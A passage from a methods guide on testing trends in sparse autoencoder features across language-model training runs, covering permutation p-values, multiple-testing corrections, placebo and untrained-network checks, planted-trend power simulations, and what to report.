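Adding 1 counts the true arrangement among the possible ones. Without it, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes would give about 30 genes a p-value of exactly zero even if none were affected, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them (Phipson and Smyth, 2010, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that, under stated conditions, the formula is exact when the sampled arrangements are all different. Repeats make it slightly too cautious, but the difference is negligible with this many arrangements.

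Meeting the Bonferroni threshold requires $R+1$ to be at least 655,360. At that minimum, a feature passes only if no shuffle equals or exceeds its observed test statistic. A feature with an exact p-value of 0.000001 would pass about half the time, and ten times as many shuffles would raise this to about 87 per cent.

Each shuffle rearranges 21 labels and leaves the activations unchanged, so testing 32,768 features with 655,360 shuffles takes about 450 billion multiplications, or a few minutes at most on an ordinary computer. The number of shuffles becomes a constraint when each one has to repeat a longer pipeline, such as MoRFI's 1,000 bootstrap replicates. In that case, several methods need far fewer shuffles.

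| Method | Minimum number of shuffles |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 655,359 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 30 features selected | 21,845 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 300 features selected | 2,184 |
| Bonferroni with a pooled null | 20 |
| Largest correlation in each shuffle | 19 |

For Benjamini-Hochberg, the minimum is about 655,360 divided by the number of features selected. The last row shows the Westfall-Young method, which needs only an adjusted p-value of 0.05.

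These minimums leave no room for random error, so a real analysis should use many more. *Gene set enrichment analysis for non-monotone association and multiple experimental categories* reports that, with 1,000 shuffles on a standard example, the estimated false discovery rate for one set of genes ranged from 0.09 to 0.38 depending only on the random seed.

Stopping early also reduces the number of shuffles. Under a rule by Besag and Clifford, the analyst stops shuffling for a feature once, say, ten shuffles have produced a trend at least as strong as the observed one. With a ceiling of 655,359 shuffles, an unaffected feature would need only about 120 on average. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) extends early stopping to significant features. In one example, a test can reach significance after 190 shuffles, while the ordinary method needs at least 950.

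A pooled null compares each feature with the shuffled results of all features together, so 100 shuffles give about 3.3 million values. *Identification of significant features in DNA microarray data* (2013) describes this as a way to estimate very small p-values. Pooling assumes that chance produces the same distribution of correlations for every feature. Shuffled correlations among 21 runs all have a mean of zero and a variance of 1/20, but their extreme values can differ from feature to feature.

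For example, suppose a feature is inactive in the 12 runs with up to 50 per cent unknown facts and equally active in the other nine. Its correlation is 0.90. There are 293,930 ways to choose which nine runs are active, and only two give a correlation this strong in either direction. The p-value from the feature's own null is therefore 0.0000068, which is above the Bonferroni threshold. A pooled null made up mostly of features with normal variation could easily give a p-value below the threshold.

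Pooling also doesn't remove the dependence between features. According to *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), correlation between genes can make the overall null distribution much wider or narrower than theory predicts. Since separate shuffles take so little compute in this design, I would use a pooled null only for a pipeline that is too slow to repeat thousands of times.

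### Placebo runs

A placebo experiment applies the whole analysis to data that cannot contain the effect. Brain researchers do this with scans of people at rest. In *Precision fMRI and cluster-failure in the individual brain*, nine volunteers lay in a scanner without instructions. The researchers analysed the 16 recordings as if the volunteers had been performing one of four tasks, so any activation they detected was false.

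For checkpoints, the team would train 21 models on the same mixture, such as the one with 50 per cent unknown facts, and label them as if they came from seven different mixtures. Every feature the procedure selects is then a false positive. The team can reassign the labels at random many times and check that at least one feature passes the family-wise correction in no more than about 5 per cent of the reassignments.

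Random relabelling is a good check on the code, but a correctly coded shuffling test will always pass it. It is more informative about the parts of the analysis that aren't guaranteed to pass. It can show how many features get a selection frequency of 1 from chance variation in training alone, and how often the bootstrap intervals contain zero, which should be about 95 per cent of the time.

To test whether the real labels are exchangeable, the team should assign the placebo labels before training and treat each placebo group exactly as it treats the real mixtures, including the order of the runs and the machines used. This gives only one arrangement of the labels, so it would probably reveal only large problems. About 1,638 of 32,768 features should have an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, but correlations between features can make the count much higher or lower. Randomly relabelling the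 same models shows how much the count can vary.

Using published reruns takes less compute than training new ones. Van der Wal and colleagues released three versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that change only the order of the training data. Because these versions start from the same initial weights, one SAE may fit them all. Three versions are too few to test the full procedure, but they could show how much features vary between runs.

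### Untrained networks

Untrained networks can show whether a result depends on anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations with classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the classifiers for every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies. When the task was to recognise parts of speech, only the classifiers for the middle layers were distinguishable from those for the random copies.

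Good SAE scores don't rule this problem out. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs trained on random networks often reconstruct activations about as well as those trained on real models, and that their features get similar interpretability scores.

For the mixture experiment, the team could fine-tune randomly initialised copies of Llama on the same training sets. These copies start with no knowledge of either the "known" or the "unknown" facts, but the unknown facts may involve rarer or longer names, which could still affect the copies' features. If many features trend in the random copies too, differences in the text might explain some of the trends in the real model. The random copies need their own SAE, so the team can compare only the number and strength of the trends.

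*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a null that takes much less compute, a random rotation of the activations. The team would apply the same rotation to the activation vectors of all 21 models before they enter the SAE. Every shift between models keeps its size, but the SAE's directions no longer align with any particular structure in the activations. If rotated data produce as many trending features as the originals, the trends probably reflect a broad shift in the activations and are weak evidence about individual features. Twenty rotations are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

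### Planted trends

Placebos measure false positives, but a test that never selects anything would pass them perfectly. To measure power, the team can plant known trends in the placebo data:

1. Choose 200 active features at random.
2. Multiply their activations by a factor that grows with the placebo label, so that a feature still fires on the same questions.
3. Run the full procedure.
4. Record the share of planted features it finds and the share of its selections that were not planted.
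5. Repeat with new features, new labels and trends of different sizes.

Tibshirani (2006), in *A simple method for assessing sample sizes in microarray experiments*, does something similar for genes. He starts from a permutation analysis of pilot data, assumes an effect of a given size, and estimates the rates of false discoveries and missed genes for different sample sizes.

The table shows how large a rise between mixtures with 0 and 100 per cent unknown facts must be for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time, assuming run effects are independent and roughly normal. The unit is the standard deviation between runs on the same mixture.

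| Runs per mixture | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg, 300 features selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Three runs per mixture are therefore enough to detect only large effects. If the planted trends are much harder to detect than the table predicts, outlying runs are a likely reason.

Multiplying activations assumes that the SAE measures each feature correctly. A more demanding simulation adds the trend to the underlying features that the SAE has to recover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) designed *SynthSAEBench* to compare types of SAE. The toolkit generates large sets of artificial activations with known features, including correlations, hierarchies and superposition. A researcher could make some of these features grow from one simulated checkpoint to the next, then use the test to measure how often a trend in one true feature appears in the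 wrong SAE feature or spreads over several.

The team can also rehearse the test on real models. *DataDecide* includes two text collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, and mixtures of the two with 25, 50 and 75 per cent DCLM-Baseline. Each of these five ordered conditions has three complete runs at the largest size, giving 15 models. SAE features may not correspond across these models, but the team can instead use the probability each model assigns to the correct answer on thousands of benchmark questions.

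### When each condition has only one run

A team that can do only seven runs can still publish useful results, as long as it presents the selected features as candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, from its framework.

Such a team can report which features change across these seven models and how stable the selection is when the questions change. It can also shuffle the mixture labels to test whether the whole list is longer than expected by chance. But without strong assumptions about the noise, it can't give any individual feature a p-value that survives correction.

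Three more runs on the 50 per cent mixture would help considerably, giving four comparable models. For a single feature, a standard deviation estimated from four runs is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. But the median over thousands of features would show whether the trends are typically larger than the differences between reruns.

If even that takes too much compute, the last few checkpoints of each run offer a rough substitute. *Signal and Noise* describes an experiment with 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten differing only in their initial weights and ten only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the final checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Fluctuations between checkpoints might therefore identify the noisiest features,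 though nobody seems to have tested this on SAE features. They can't be used as a standard error, because they could correlate closely with the variation between runs and still be much larger or smaller.

### What to report

- The claim, the unit of replication, and the number of independent runs per condition.
- What differed between runs, including seeds, data order and the choice of training examples.
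- The SAE, the layer, the activity filter, and the number of features before and after filtering.
- The trend statistic, the correction and K, and which of these choices came before the analysis.
- The number of shuffles, how they treated batches, and the smallest p-value the design allows.
- The number of features selected, with an effect size and interval for each.
- Selection frequencies, with a clear statement of what the bootstrap resampled.
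- The results of the placebo, untrained-network and planted-trend checks, including any that failed.
- Whether the trends reappear with SAEs trained from other seeds.
- The table of mean activations for every run and feature. For this design it has only 688,128 numbers, and anyone could use it to repeat the shuffling test.
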